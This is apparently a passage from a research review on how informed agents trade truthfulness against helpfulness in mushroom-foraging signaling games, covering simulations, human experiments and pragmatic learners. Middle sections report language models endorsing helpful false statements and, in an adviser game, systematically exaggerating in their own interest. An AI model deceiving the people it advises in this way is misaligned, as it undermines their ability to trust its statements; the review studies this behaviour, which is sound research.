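The last column shows how each message does across every patch the learner could face, not just the current one. The two agents that aim at good choices more than double the reward in the current patch, but their messages do slightly worse than the truthful agent's elsewhere. The combined agent leads the learner to the best mushroom less often than the action-oriented agent does, but it earns more because it also steers the learner away from the worst ones.

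The truthful agent's small advantage across all patches disappears when the agents always send the message they rate highest. The combined agent then earns 1.67 in the current patch, close to the maximum, and 0.71 across all patches, although only 49% of its messages are true. The belief-oriented agent stays at 0.539 because it does not consider what the learner needs to know. It still rates all true messages equally, so it sends "red is 0" as often as "green is +2". None of the three agents chooses the most useful of the true messages.

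In the last simulation, each agent chose its message as if the learner could pick from all nine mushrooms at once. This made both choice-oriented agents more truthful, raising the share of true messages to 44% for the action-oriented agent and 53% for the combined one. Their messages also became more useful across the 84 patches, with average rewards rising to 0.748 and 0.949.

Without randomness, the combined agent always says "green is +2", which is true and earns 1.28 across all patches. The action-oriented agent aims to get the learner to take the spotted green mushroom, the best of the nine. "Green is +2" and "spots are +2" work equally well, since each leaves this mushroom tied with two others, so the agent sends the false message, "spots are +2", half the time and averages 0.958.

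An agent with no commitment to honesty can become truthful because it cares about many possible choices. But the combined agent is always truthful partly because the game limits which messages it can send. Green is worth 2, the highest value the agent can state, so the agent cannot exaggerate it. If the agent could say "green is +3", the learner would pick green mushrooms slightly more reliably, and the agent would prefer the false message.

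### Truthfulness against relevance in people

According to Grice's account of conversation, speakers should be both truthful and relevant, but philosophers and linguists have long disagreed about how the two fit together. People often say something slightly false to be helpful. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) give an example in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* People who are asked the time often round it to a multiple of five, but they give the exact time to someone setting a watch.

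Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, tested how people balance the two in the mushroom game. Their model adds a separate term for truth:

U(u) = λ·U_relevance + (1 − λ)·U_truth.

U_relevance is the learner's expected reward, the quantity that the 2021 paper's combined agent maximises. U_truth is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The agent considers only truth when λ = 0 and only the learner's reward when λ = 1.

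Participants played the guide and advised a tourist. In the first experiment, they selected one of the 30 statements. In the second, they saw a statement that was true but unhelpful, or false but helpful, and moved a slider between saying it and staying silent. The instructions were neutral or encouraged participants to favour either truth or helpfulness.

In the first experiment, a model with both terms explained people's choices better than either term alone. In the second, participants treated neither truth nor helpfulness as an absolute priority. Under neutral instructions, they were more willing to endorse a false statement the more helpful it was.

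Linglib, a library that restates linguistic models in code for a proof checker, lists the fitted values of λ shown below. Switching from a true statement to a false one lowers U_truth by 2, so the model rates the false statement higher only if it adds more than 2(1 − λ)/λ points of expected reward.

| Instructions | λ, choosing a statement | Price of a lie | λ, endorsing a statement | Price of a lie |
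|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour truth | 0.35 | 3.7 points | 0.15 | 11.3 points |
| Neutral | 0.55 | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Favour helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

No lie in this game can gain 11.3 points, because the best and worst mushrooms differ by only 6. Even at λ = 0.90, exaggerating is not quite worthwhile in the patch with two red mushrooms and a blue one. Saying that spots are worth 2 instead of 1 gains 0.21 points, just under the 0.22 needed to justify it. A small concern for truth therefore rules out most of the minor exaggerations that the 2021 paper's agents prefer, while still allowing a lie that prevents a very bad choice.

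The neutral value of λ differs between the two experiments, so it depends partly on the task and not only on how much people care about honesty. The truth term is also crude because it treats "spots are +2" and "spots are −2" as equally false when the correct value is 1, although a guide might see the first as harmless rounding and the second as a serious lie.

### Language models as mushroom guides

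Liu and colleagues gave the same two tasks to seven language models, all of which newer systems have since overtaken. They asked each model for 30 responses per patch, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. From the statements the models chose, they estimated λ:

| Model | λ, direct answer | λ, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
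| LLaMA 2 Chat | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Reasoning moved most of the models towards helpfulness, and the evidence for this shift was extremely strong in four of the seven. Most models also made more false statements when they reasoned first, and far more of those statements were helpful. The LLaMA and Mixtral models reasoned mostly about what would help the tourist, which may explain why they gave less weight to truth.

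GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were always truthful and generally helpful. This was possible because the list of 30 statements usually contains one that is both true and useful. Their λ values were close to those of people whose instructions encouraged them to favour truth.

Two of the models, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, also had versions from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In both cases, the later version was more truthful and more helpful. A higher λ does not necessarily mean more false statements, because λ measures only the relative weight of truthfulness and helpfulness, not how well a model achieves them. LLaMA 2 Chat, the later version of LLaMA 2, had a higher λ than the original but was truthful more often.

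The second task had no slider. The models had to either make a given statement or stay silent, which forced them to choose between truth and helpfulness. Under neutral instructions, the untrained versions of LLaMA 2 and Mixtral favoured helpfulness, and training made both more balanced. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned first, it was stricter about truth than people were. It refused to make false statements however helpful they were, but made true ones only when they helped.

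Instructions could change this behaviour in GPT-4 Turbo but not reliably in the smaller models. When told to be helpful, GPT-4 Turbo endorsed some false statements and came closer to what people do by default. But when told to be honest, it still withheld true statements that would mislead the tourist. Mixtral Instruct became less truthful when told to be honest, and LLaMA 2 Chat became less helpful when told to be helpful.

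Liu and colleagues replaced the mushrooms with houses in a new town and meals in a restaurant, keeping the same structure of features and values. The three GPT models put more weight on honesty here than in the mushroom game, and without reasoning they put almost all their weight on it. When told to be honest about houses, GPT-4 Turbo now endorsed all the true statements. When told to be helpful, it still endorsed some false ones, though fewer than people did. A model's λ in the mushroom game therefore does not reliably predict how it will advise people on other subjects.

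More recent evidence comes from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi, 2026), which uses an economic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which an adviser and a listener want different things. The adviser knows a number that the listener needs, but wants the listener to act as if it were somewhat higher. In theory, the adviser can credibly reveal only which of several broad ranges contains the number, because the listener would not trust anything more precise.

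The language models instead revealed the number almost completely, adding a steady exaggeration that grew with their own bias. A listener who knew the size of the exaggeration could subtract it to recover the number. Telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference, whereas similar instructions had changed GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour in the mushroom game. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the theory prescribes, those built for reasoning named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the others did so in at most 0.5%. Some models could therefore follow the theoretical strategy with a hint but did not adopt it unprompted. The models exaggerated in the adviser's interest, while the mushroom guide exaggerates for the learner's benefit, so a model that exaggerates in one game might not do so in the other.

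## Instructions for the present choice, descriptions for later ones

The guides in the signaling bandit can only state the value of a feature, and in most of the simulations they consider only the current patch. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues let the guide (the informed agent) also name a mushroom to take, and the guide takes into account the patches that the forager (the learner) will later visit alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues set out the model earlier in 2022 in a workshop paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, but tested it only in simulations.

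### How a literal learner responds

There are nine possible instructions, one for each kind of mushroom. A literal learner takes the named mushroom if it grows in the patch and otherwise picks at random. An instruction therefore affects the learner's choice only in patches that contain the named mushroom.

The descriptions are the same 30 as before, and the literal learner still interprets them by discarding every reward function that contradicts the description. After hearing "blue is −2", for example, it will nearly always avoid blue mushrooms, in this patch and any other, but has no preference among the rest.

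A short calculation shows how little an instruction helps in later patches. A patch holds three of the nine kinds, so the named mushroom grows in one patch out of three. If it is worth r, the learner earns r there. In the other patches the learner picks at random among the remaining eight kinds, which are worth −r/8 on average because the nine values add up to zero. The expected reward in an unknown patch is therefore

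r/3 − (2/3)(r/8) = r/4.

The spotted red mushroom is worth 1, but a learner told to take it earns an average of 0.25 in a later patch. Even the best instruction, to take the spotted green mushroom, yields an average of only 0.75. A learner told "Green is +2" earns an average of 1.28, because although only a third of all kinds are green, about three quarters of patches contain at least one green mushroom.

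### Adding up present and future

The guide rates a message by the reward it will bring the learner. For the current patch, this reward, written Present(u), is the same expected reward that the combined agent maximises in the 2021 simulations.

The guide does not know which patches will come up later, so it averages the same quantity over all possible patches. This average is Future(u).

With a horizon of H, the learner makes one choice in the current patch and H − 1 choices elsewhere. Each later patch is an independent random draw, and the learner applies the same message in all of them, so every later choice has the same expected reward. The expected total is Present + (H − 1)·Future. Dividing by H gives the average reward per choice:

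U = (1/H)·Present + (1 − 1/H)·Future.

At H = 1, only the present choice counts. At H = 4, it has a weight of one quarter, and its weight approaches zero as H grows.

Here is an example with invented values. An instruction is worth 2.0 now and 0.2 in each later choice, while a description is worth 1.5 now and 0.8 later. The two messages earn the same total when

2.0 + 0.2(H − 1) = 1.5 + 0.8(H − 1),

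which gives H = 1 + 0.5/0.6, or about 1.8. For a single choice, the guide should give the instruction. For two choices, the description is already slightly better, with an average of 1.15 per choice against 1.10, and for four choices it is well ahead, at 0.98 against 0.65.

In general, the two messages break even when the number of later choices equals the instruction's advantage on the present choice divided by the description's advantage on each later choice. The break-even horizon is this ratio plus 1, because the horizon also counts the present choice. A longer horizon can only favour the message with the higher future value. As in the paperclips example, the learner sees no rewards between choices, so it never corrects itself.

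The workshop version leaves out the division by H. This does not change which message is best, but it affects a guide that chooses with some randomness. Without the division, the differences in value between messages grow with the horizon, so the same guide chooses more consistently on longer trips. Dividing by H makes its consistency depend only on how much the messages differ in average reward per choice.

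### One patch at several horizons

Sumers and colleagues simulate a guide in one starting patch at increasingly long horizons. At short horizons, the guide steers the learner to the spotted red mushroom, sometimes with an instruction and sometimes with a description. At longer ones it warns the learner about blue, and at the longest it describes green, although the patch has no green mushrooms.

The patch from the last section, with a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a striped blue one worth −3, produces the same sequence. The table shows the value U of four messages:

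| Message | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the spotted red mushroom | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Spots are +2 | 0.99 | **0.81** | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Blue is −2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | **0.84** | 0.91 |
| Green is +2 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | **1.08** |

At H = 1, the instruction scores only 0.01 higher than the description "spots are +2", which leads the learner to the same mushroom. The simulated guide chooses almost optimally (β = 10), but because the gap is so small, it is only about 1.1 times as likely to give the instruction as the description.

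From H = 3, "blue is −2" is the best message. It leaves the learner choosing at random between the two red mushrooms, which loses half a point now, but it helps in every patch with blue mushrooms. "Green is +2" becomes the best message at H = 5. It doesn't help in the current patch, where the learner picks at random and loses 0.67 points on average, so it takes several later choices to make up the loss.

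As the horizon lengthens, the guide gives true descriptions of blue and green instead of a false description of spots. The combined agent similarly became more truthful when it considered all nine mushrooms at once.

### All 84 starting patches

Sumers and colleagues then repeated the simulation for all 84 possible starting patches and for horizons from 1 to 10. They compared a guide that could only give instructions with one that could only give descriptions.

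At H = 1, the instructing guide earns 1.75 on average, the highest possible reward, because it can always name the best mushroom in the patch. The describing guide does nearly as well. In the 2021 simulations, it can earn 1.67 by choosing descriptions for the current patch alone.

The gap is small because in 75 of the 84 patches, at least one description singles out the best mushroom. In the other nine, the best mushroom shares its colour with one rival and its pattern with the other. For example, if the best mushroom is spotted green and its rivals are solid green and spotted red, praising green leaves it tied with the solid green one, and praising spots leaves it tied with the spotted red one.

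Descriptions earn more than instructions at longer horizons. With H = 2, a guide that names the best mushroom in the patch earns 1.75 now and about 0.44 later, an average of 1.09 per choice. Descriptions chosen only for the current patch earn 1.67 now and 0.71 later, an average of 1.19, and a guide that also considers the second patch can do better. In the workshop version of their paper, Sumers and colleagues find that a guide able to use either type of message uses only descriptions once H is above 2.

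A guide restricted to instructions also adapts less to the horizon. Even at H = 10, its messages yield more reward in the current patch than in later ones, whereas the describing guide's yield nearly the same in both. The instructing guide has little to gain by looking ahead, because no instruction is worth more than 0.75 in an unknown patch.

### Why more options favour instructions

An instruction can always identify the best mushroom, but a description of one feature can't if other mushrooms share that feature. In larger patches, the best mushroom is more likely to share each of its features with another. If all nine kinds grow in the patch, "take the spotted green mushroom" earns the learner 3 points. The best description, "green is +2", leaves the learner choosing among three green mushrooms with an average value of 2. Instructions therefore earn 1 point more than descriptions in this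 patch, compared with 0.08 more in patches of three.

Sumers and colleagues confirm this in simulations with larger patches, where the guide gives instructions more often. They attribute this to the instruction's precision in the current patch. A further reason in this game is that there are only nine kinds of mushroom, so a larger later patch is more likely to contain the one the guide named. With n mushrooms per patch, an instruction to take a mushroom worth r earns r(n − 1)/8 in an average later patch. For the spotted green mushroom, this is 0.75 with three per patch, 1.5 with five and 2.25 with seven. No description of a single feature can earn more than 2, so in patches of seven or more the best instruction beats every such description, even for choices the guide cannot foresee.

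The finding that descriptions help more with later choices therefore depends on how often the same options return. An instruction to pick one kind of mushroom is almost useless later if the forager rarely meets the same kind twice, but it is all the forager needs if nearly every kind grows in every patch.

### What people chose to say

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play a mushroom guide who advises tourists. They excluded 20 who failed comprehension or attention checks. The other 99 each advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 messages.

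For each tourist, participants saw one patch and the number of unknown patches the tourist would later visit alone. That number was zero, one or three, so the horizon, including the visible patch, was 1, 2 or 4. Participants could look up the value of every feature and every mushroom at any time. They also knew that a tourist who could not find the mushroom named in an instruction would pick one at random. The researchers told participants to choose the most helpful message, and participants never found out how the tourists fared.

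Participants built their messages from drop-down menus. These allowed more descriptions than instructions, which would have made describing harder. The researchers therefore removed the features worth nothing (red and solid) and the value 0, leaving 16 descriptions and nine instructions. They also varied which features were valuable from person to person, in case people noticed colours more readily than patterns.

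People gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and mostly described features to those visiting more than one. Individuals differed considerably in how much they favored instructions, but nearly all described more as the horizon grew. According to the main text, 96 of the 99 people used both types of message, but the breakdown in the appendix gives 93, with three people who only instructed and three who only described.

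The researchers used chi-squared tests to check whether the choice of messages changed with the horizon:

| Change in horizon | Messages compared | Chi-squared (26 degrees of freedom) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 1,856 | 336.1 | < 0.001 |
| From 2 to 4 | 1,833 | 40.3 | 0.04 |

If the horizon made no difference, the statistic would average about 26, so the change from one patch to two is clear, while the change from two to four is slight. A standard chi-squared test also treats all the messages as independent, although each person sent 28 of them, so a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence. The model predicts that most of the switch to descriptions happens early, so a small second change is consistent with it. But people might instead have followed a simpler rule, such as "instruct if this is the only patch, otherwise describe", and three horizons are too few to rule that out.

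The instructions also suggest that people thought about value beyond the patch. About 43% of them named the spotted green mushroom, the best of the nine, although it grows in only a third of patches. This fits the model, in which an instruction to take that mushroom has the highest present and future value. People may also simply have found it natural to point out such a good mushroom.

### True descriptions where the model exaggerates

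The model's one wrong prediction was that guides would often say "spots are +2" when the true value was +1, because the exaggeration makes the learner pick spotted mushrooms more reliably. People almost always gave the true value.

In the patch with the two red mushrooms, telling the truth about spots loses about 0.2 points at H = 1. The loss is much smaller on longer trips, where the most useful messages are about green and blue, because the menu had no exaggerated values for those colors. The experiment could therefore detect a preference for truth mainly in messages about patterns.

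The design may also have encouraged truthfulness. Participants had to pass a quiz on the correct feature values before they could play. The eight attention checks required them to describe a pattern and counted the true value as the right answer. The button for giving a description read "Teach Them", and knowingly giving a wrong number may feel more dishonest to a teacher than giving a tip does to a guide. Participants also received no feedback, so they could not discover that exaggeration works.

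Sumers and colleagues conclude that the guide's objective should include truth as well as reward. Their later model includes both, using the weight λ.

### When patches repeat or the guide can speak again

The horizon formula depends on the patches being independent. Suppose that in the invented example half of the later patches are exact copies of the first. The instruction is then worth an average of 1.1 per later choice, halfway between 2.0 and 0.2, and the description is worth 1.15. The description's later advantage shrinks from 0.6 to 0.05, and the break-even horizon rises from 1.8 to 11. A forager who keeps returning to the same wood may do better with an instruction, even on a long trip.

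The guide also speaks only once. If it could accompany the forager to four patches and speak in each, it could give four instructions worth 2.0 each, or 8.0 in total. A single description earns 3.9 over the same four patches. The description uses three fewer messages, so it would be better only if sending each message reduced the score by more than about 1.4 points. For Sumers and colleagues, a short horizon therefore means frequent guidance, even if the task is long.

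Two further assumptions make the learner's job easier. The learner knows what every word refers to, so it never mistakes a striped mushroom for a spotted one. It also doesn't need to plan, because picking one mushroom has no effect on the next patch. In a task with many steps, a learner might know what is valuable but not how to get it. Sumers and colleagues expect such tasks to call for other kinds of messages, including instructions at different levels of detail and descriptions of what actions lead to.

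As another extension, the workshop version suggests that if the learner can also explore alone, the guide should consider how hard each fact would be to discover. Sumers and colleagues cite evidence that even young children do this when they decide what to teach.

### Reusable answers in a crafting game

Later studies have taken up some of these complications without testing the horizon formula itself. In *How²*, Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2025) study instructions at different levels of detail. Their learner is a language model that has to craft items in a version of Minecraft by moving ingredients from an inventory to a grid. It can ask a simulated informed agent how to make something and store the answer for later.

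The most specific answers list exact moves, such as moving one item from inventory slot 12 to the top left of the grid. These moves don't work if the item is in a different slot. Other answers group the steps under subgoals and name the ingredients without saying where they are. Others explain the recipe in ordinary language.

The researchers compared a learner that asked afresh whenever it needed help with one that reused stored answers. They did so on two sets of 570 tasks. In one set, each item came up 1.6 times on average, and in the other 5.3 times. The table gives the share of tasks completed:

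| Type of answer | Few repeats: fresh | Few repeats: reused | Many repeats: fresh | Many repeats: reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact moves | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Steps under subgoals | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary language | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Without any help, the learner completed about 20%. Exact moves did best when the learner used them immediately, although their lead over subgoals was not statistically significant. They did worst when the learner reused them, and the gap widened when items came up more often. The mushroom model predicts this pattern for a message tied to the present situation.

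Some of the drop, for all three types of answer, occurred because about a sixth of the tasks were impossible, and a stored recipe does not show that an ingredient is missing today. The learner could also edit specific answers to make them easier to reuse. When it replaced slot numbers with item names before storing an answer, its success with reused exact moves rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the set with many repeats. An informed agent that expects this kind of editing has less reason to generalise its answers. Dagan and colleagues used only simulated informed agents, which always gave correct answers and did not choose the level of detail.

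### Advice for whole games and alerts in sequence

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, keep the single message but let people write it freely. A player who has finished a video game writes advice for the next player, who then plays four levels with up to 15 lives. The ten games require planning, and the learner also finds out things for itself. In the model of this learner, a theory T of the game's rules gains credibility from experience E and from the advice L:

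P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T)·P(L | T)·P(T).

To estimate P(L | T), the researchers ask a language model how likely someone who believed theory T would be to write advice L. Advice such as "avoid yellow" therefore supports theories in which yellow objects kill the player. In experiments with 120 people and in simulations, advice sped up learning and reduced risky moves.

Such advice can describe what actions lead to as well as what is valuable, which the mushroom guide cannot do. But the simulated adviser in Colas and colleagues' model puts its best theory of the game into words without calculating how much reward those words will bring. The study shows that one message can help in a long task, but it therefore does not test whether advisers should describe more and instruct less as the task gets longer.

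Timing matters when an agent sends several messages in a row. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) considers a system that gives a person spoken alerts during a fast-changing task. A more specific alert takes longer to say and can delay the next one. The system plans the whole sequence using a model of what the listener already expects, and leaves out what the listener can probably infer. The paper notes that planners of this kind had previously been tested only with simulated listeners, who always infer the missing information as intended. A person may instead wonder whether the system has overlooked something.

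## Inferring rewards and horizon from what was said

A pragmatic learner infers the feature values behind an instruction, so it can use the instruction even in patches where the named mushroom does not grow. Sumers and colleagues built such a learner and tested it on the 2,772 messages from their mushroom guides. What the learner should infer depends on how far ahead the guide was planning.

### When the learner knows the horizon

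The learner starts from the guide's choice rule. A guide who knows the feature values w, sees patch s and plans for horizon H sends message u with probability

S₁(u | w, s, H) ∝ exp[β·U(u, w, s, H)],

where U is the average reward per choice that combines present and future value. By Bayes' rule, the learner's belief about the feature values is then

L₁(w | s, u, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, s, H)·P(w).

Six features with five possible values each give 15,625 possible lists w, which the learner starts out treating as equally likely. For each list, the learner calculates how likely the guide would have been to choose this message from the 25 available in the experiment. It then averages the feature values across the lists, weighting each list by its updated probability, and uses these averages to pick mushrooms.

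In a smaller version that can be worked by hand, the patch holds a spotted red mushroom, a solid red one and a striped blue one, and the horizon is 1. The learner knows every value except whether spots are worth 1 and stripes −1, or the reverse. The guide can only name one of the three mushrooms, and β = 3. If spots are worth 1, the mushrooms are worth 1, 0 and −3, and the guide names the spotted red one with probability 0.95. If spots are worth −1, the mushrooms are worth −1, 0 and −1, and the guide names the spotted red one with probability 0.05. After hearing "take the spotted red mushroom", the learner is 95% sure that spots are the good pattern. In a later patch it will prefer a spotted green mushroom to a striped green one, although the guide mentioned neither.

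### When the learner has to infer the horizon

A learner usually does not know how far ahead the informed agent is thinking, and assuming either a short or a long horizon can mislead it.

A learner that assumes H = 1 generalises cautiously. No green mushroom grows in this patch, so the value of green doesn't affect what the tourist can earn there, and a guide with a horizon of 1 would choose the same messages whatever green was worth. The learner therefore infers nothing about green from any message. A learner that assumes H = 4 does draw an inference when green goes unmentioned, because a guide thinking about three later patches might have mentioned green if it were very good or very bad. But if the guide was thinking only about the visible patch, that inference is unjustified.

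The alternative is to treat the horizon as a second unknown. The learner considers every combination of w and H, then adds up the probabilities over the horizons:

L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ S₁(u | w, s, H)·P(H)·P(w), summed over H.

This gives the same result as averaging the beliefs of several learners, each assuming a different horizon, with more weight on the horizons that make the message more likely.

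Here is an example with invented numbers. Before the message, the learner considers horizons 1 and 4 equally likely. It expects a guide to choose a description 20% of the time at H = 1 and 80% of the time at H = 4. If it hears a description, its probability for the long horizon becomes

(0.8 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If it hears an instruction, the same calculation gives 0.2.

Suppose the message is about spots, and the learner wants to know whether green is extreme, meaning worth 2 or −2. The prior probability is 40%, since these are two of the five possible values. If H = 1, it stays at 40%. If H = 4, say the guide's silence about green lowers it to 10%. After a description, the learner's probability is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, so it mostly concludes that green does not matter much. After an instruction, the probability is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%, so the learner has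 hardly changed its mind.

Sumers and colleagues' simulation shows the same result with six possible horizons from 1 to 10. An instruction to take the spotted red mushroom suggests a short horizon. If the guide instead recommends that mushroom by describing spots as valuable, this suggests a longer horizon and also identifies spots as the valuable feature. When the simulated guide says that green is worth 2, the learner infers that no pattern is likely to be worth 2 or −2.

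### What the learners recovered from people's messages

The researchers gave each human message to five learners and calculated what each would earn, on average, over all 84 possible patches, where the maximum is 1.75. They also measured regret over 25 choices in which the learner could see its own results. Sumers and colleagues report these averages:

| Learner | Reward per choice across all patches | Regret after 25 choices |
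|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

After a single message, the best learner earned over half of what it could have earned with full knowledge. All four pragmatic learners earned more than the literal one, and the advantage was largest when the guide advised a tourist with only one patch to visit.

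Assuming H = 4 worked much better than assuming H = 1, although each assumption was correct for about a third of the messages. This is partly because the measure leaves out the extra importance of the visible patch, which favours a learner that generalises widely.

The learner that inferred the horizon did slightly better than the one that knew it, by 0.011 points per choice (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.017), although one would expect the extra knowledge to help. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to people not following the model exactly, even when the researchers set the horizon. Some guides may have given general advice to a tourist with one patch to visit. A learner that knows H = 1 would interpret this advice as a comment on the visible patch, while a learner that infers the horizon can treat it as general. The inferred horizon is therefore closer to a measure of how general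 the guide meant to be than to a count of patches.

The researchers chose β = 3 because it worked best on these same messages, which may slightly overstate how well the pragmatic learners did. But the learner that inferred the horizon earned more than the literal learner with any β from 1 to 10, scoring between 0.85 and 0.94.

A more serious limitation is that every participant taught essentially the same reward function. The researchers varied which colours and patterns carried which values, but converted all the answers back to the original scheme. The experiment therefore shows that the learner can recover one set of values, with one very good colour and one very bad one, but does not test whether it would do as well with other sets.

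### Why the gain comes from instructions

The overall advantage of 0.15 over the literal learner hides two opposite effects:

| Type of message | Number | Change from pragmatic interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,203 | +0.42 |
| Description | 1,569 | −0.07 |

An instruction to pick a particular mushroom helps a literal learner only in patches where that mushroom grows, but a pragmatic learner uses the instruction to estimate the rewards associated with colours and patterns, and can apply those estimates in nearly every patch.

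A description already gives a feature's value, so the learner has less to infer. The pragmatic learner can still draw conclusions about the features the guide did not mention, but it also doubts the stated value because its model of the guide includes no preference for truth. The human guides almost always gave the true value.

A learner could combine the two approaches by interpreting instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally. Based on the averages above, it would have earned about 0.98 on these messages, more than any learner in the study. Sumers and colleagues propose adding a preference for truth to the model. This would be more principled, because the learner could rely on the stated value and still draw conclusions from what the guide left out.

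### Combining a message with experience

The regret figures come from a learner that also sees the rewards of the mushrooms it picks. Like Peltola and colleagues' learner, it uses Thompson sampling, so in each patch it acts on one list of feature values drawn at random from its current belief. As it sees more rewards, it becomes more certain, the draws vary less, and it settles on the good mushrooms.

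To also use a message, the learner draws at least 100 candidate lists from the belief based on its own results. It weights each candidate by its probability given the message, then draws one and acts on it. Sumers and colleagues ran this procedure five times for each message, for a total of 13,860 runs of 25 choices per learner.

Compared with learning alone, taking the message literally reduced regret by 1.91 points, and interpreting it pragmatically with a known horizon reduced it by 2.72, so most of the reduction came from having a message at all. The paper describes its settings as arbitrary and notes that noisier rewards would make learning alone harder and a message more valuable.

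The literal learner also does worse than it had to, because in these runs it takes the named mushroom whenever it can, whatever it has learned since. About 57% of the instructions named a mushroom other than the best of the nine. If the guide said "take the spotted red mushroom", which is worth 1, the learner must take it even in patches that also hold a solid green one worth 2 or a spotted green one worth 3. Once the learner knows the value of every feature, it loses an average of 0.24 points per choice across all patches by following this instruction, or about 6 points in 25 choices. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that a more flexible way of following instructions would avoid this. A learner that obeyed only until it knew of a better mushroom in the patch might have closed part of the gap.

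Of the two best learners, the one that knew the horizon had 0.12 less regret than the one that inferred it (p = 0.03), but the one that inferred it earned slightly more reward from the message alone. Sumers and colleagues think this is probably because the learner that infers the horizon remains more uncertain.

Uncertainty has little effect on the first measure because that learner acts on its average estimate of each feature, whereas under Thompson sampling it acts on one random draw. Suppose one learner is certain that spots are worth 1, while another considers 0 and 2 equally likely. Both have an average estimate of 1, so they would make the same choices on the first measure. But if Thompson sampling is used to choose between a spotted mushroom and an otherwise identical one whose pattern is known to be worth 0.5, the second learner will draw 0 for spots half the time and pick the wrong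 mushroom. This exploration would be useful if spots might be worth nothing, but here the average was already correct, so it only loses reward. Both differences between the two learners being compared are small, so the result gives little reason to prefer one to the other. A learner that does not know the horizon has to infer or assume it anyway.

### When the informed agent is not teaching

A pragmatic learner may also be wrong to assume that the informed agent is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to take a teacher literally or to treat someone who is not teaching as a teacher. They study demonstrations, so their literal learner still infers rewards from what it sees, but it assumes that the person is doing the task for its own sake.

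In one example, a learner knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to know whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just walking uses grass and pavement equally often, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

A learner who starts with even odds that walking on the grass is forbidden now sees a person walking on the pavement. A literal learner raises the probability that it is forbidden to 2/3. A pragmatic learner becomes certain that it is forbidden, because it assumes the person is teaching, and a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. This certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking.

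Some invented payoffs show the consequences. Crossing the grass gains the learner 3 if it is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden, and the pavement is worth 0. A literal learner crosses even after seeing someone on the pavement, because a 1/3 chance of gaining 3 outweighs a 2/3 chance of losing 1. A pragmatic learner crosses only after seeing someone on the grass. The average payoffs are:

| Learner | Person | Average payoff |
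|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Teaching | 1.5 |
| Literal | Teaching | 1 |
| Literal | Just walking | 1 |
| Pragmatic | Just walking | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, possibly with ties, in every game where both players receive the same payoff. The proof compares neighbouring pairs:

1. With a teacher, the pragmatic learner does at least as well as the literal one, because it is the best possible response to a teacher.
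2. With a literal learner, a teacher does at least as well as someone who is not teaching, because the teacher has adapted to that learner.
3. With someone who is not teaching, the literal learner does at least as well as the pragmatic one, because it is the best possible response to such a person.

The two mistaken pairs rank second and last, so mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher is always at least as bad as the reverse. This is because a teacher plans for a literal learner, who benefits even without noticing the teaching, whereas a person who is just walking has not planned for a pragmatic learner.

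However, which learner is better depends on how many people teach as well as on the order. In the grass example, a pragmatic learner averages 0.75 + 0.75q if a share q of people teach, while a literal learner always averages 1. The pragmatic learner is therefore better if more than a third of people teach. The literal learner is safer in that its worst case is less bad.

### The test on human demonstrations

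Milli and Dragan tested both learners on demonstrations from a coloured-tile experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, in which half of the 60 participants were trying to teach. Each learner had to guess which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. The demonstrator models used settings that an earlier study had fitted to human demonstrations.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic learner paired with people who were not teaching did significantly worse than the literal learner paired with people who were teaching. The pragmatic learner should have had the advantage with people who were trying to teach, but it was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly so. It did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was how real teachers differed from the model.

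One difference is that some people in the teaching group hardly taught. The teaching model described only 70.0% of the group better than the literal model did. In the other group, the literal model was the better description for 89.7% of people. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

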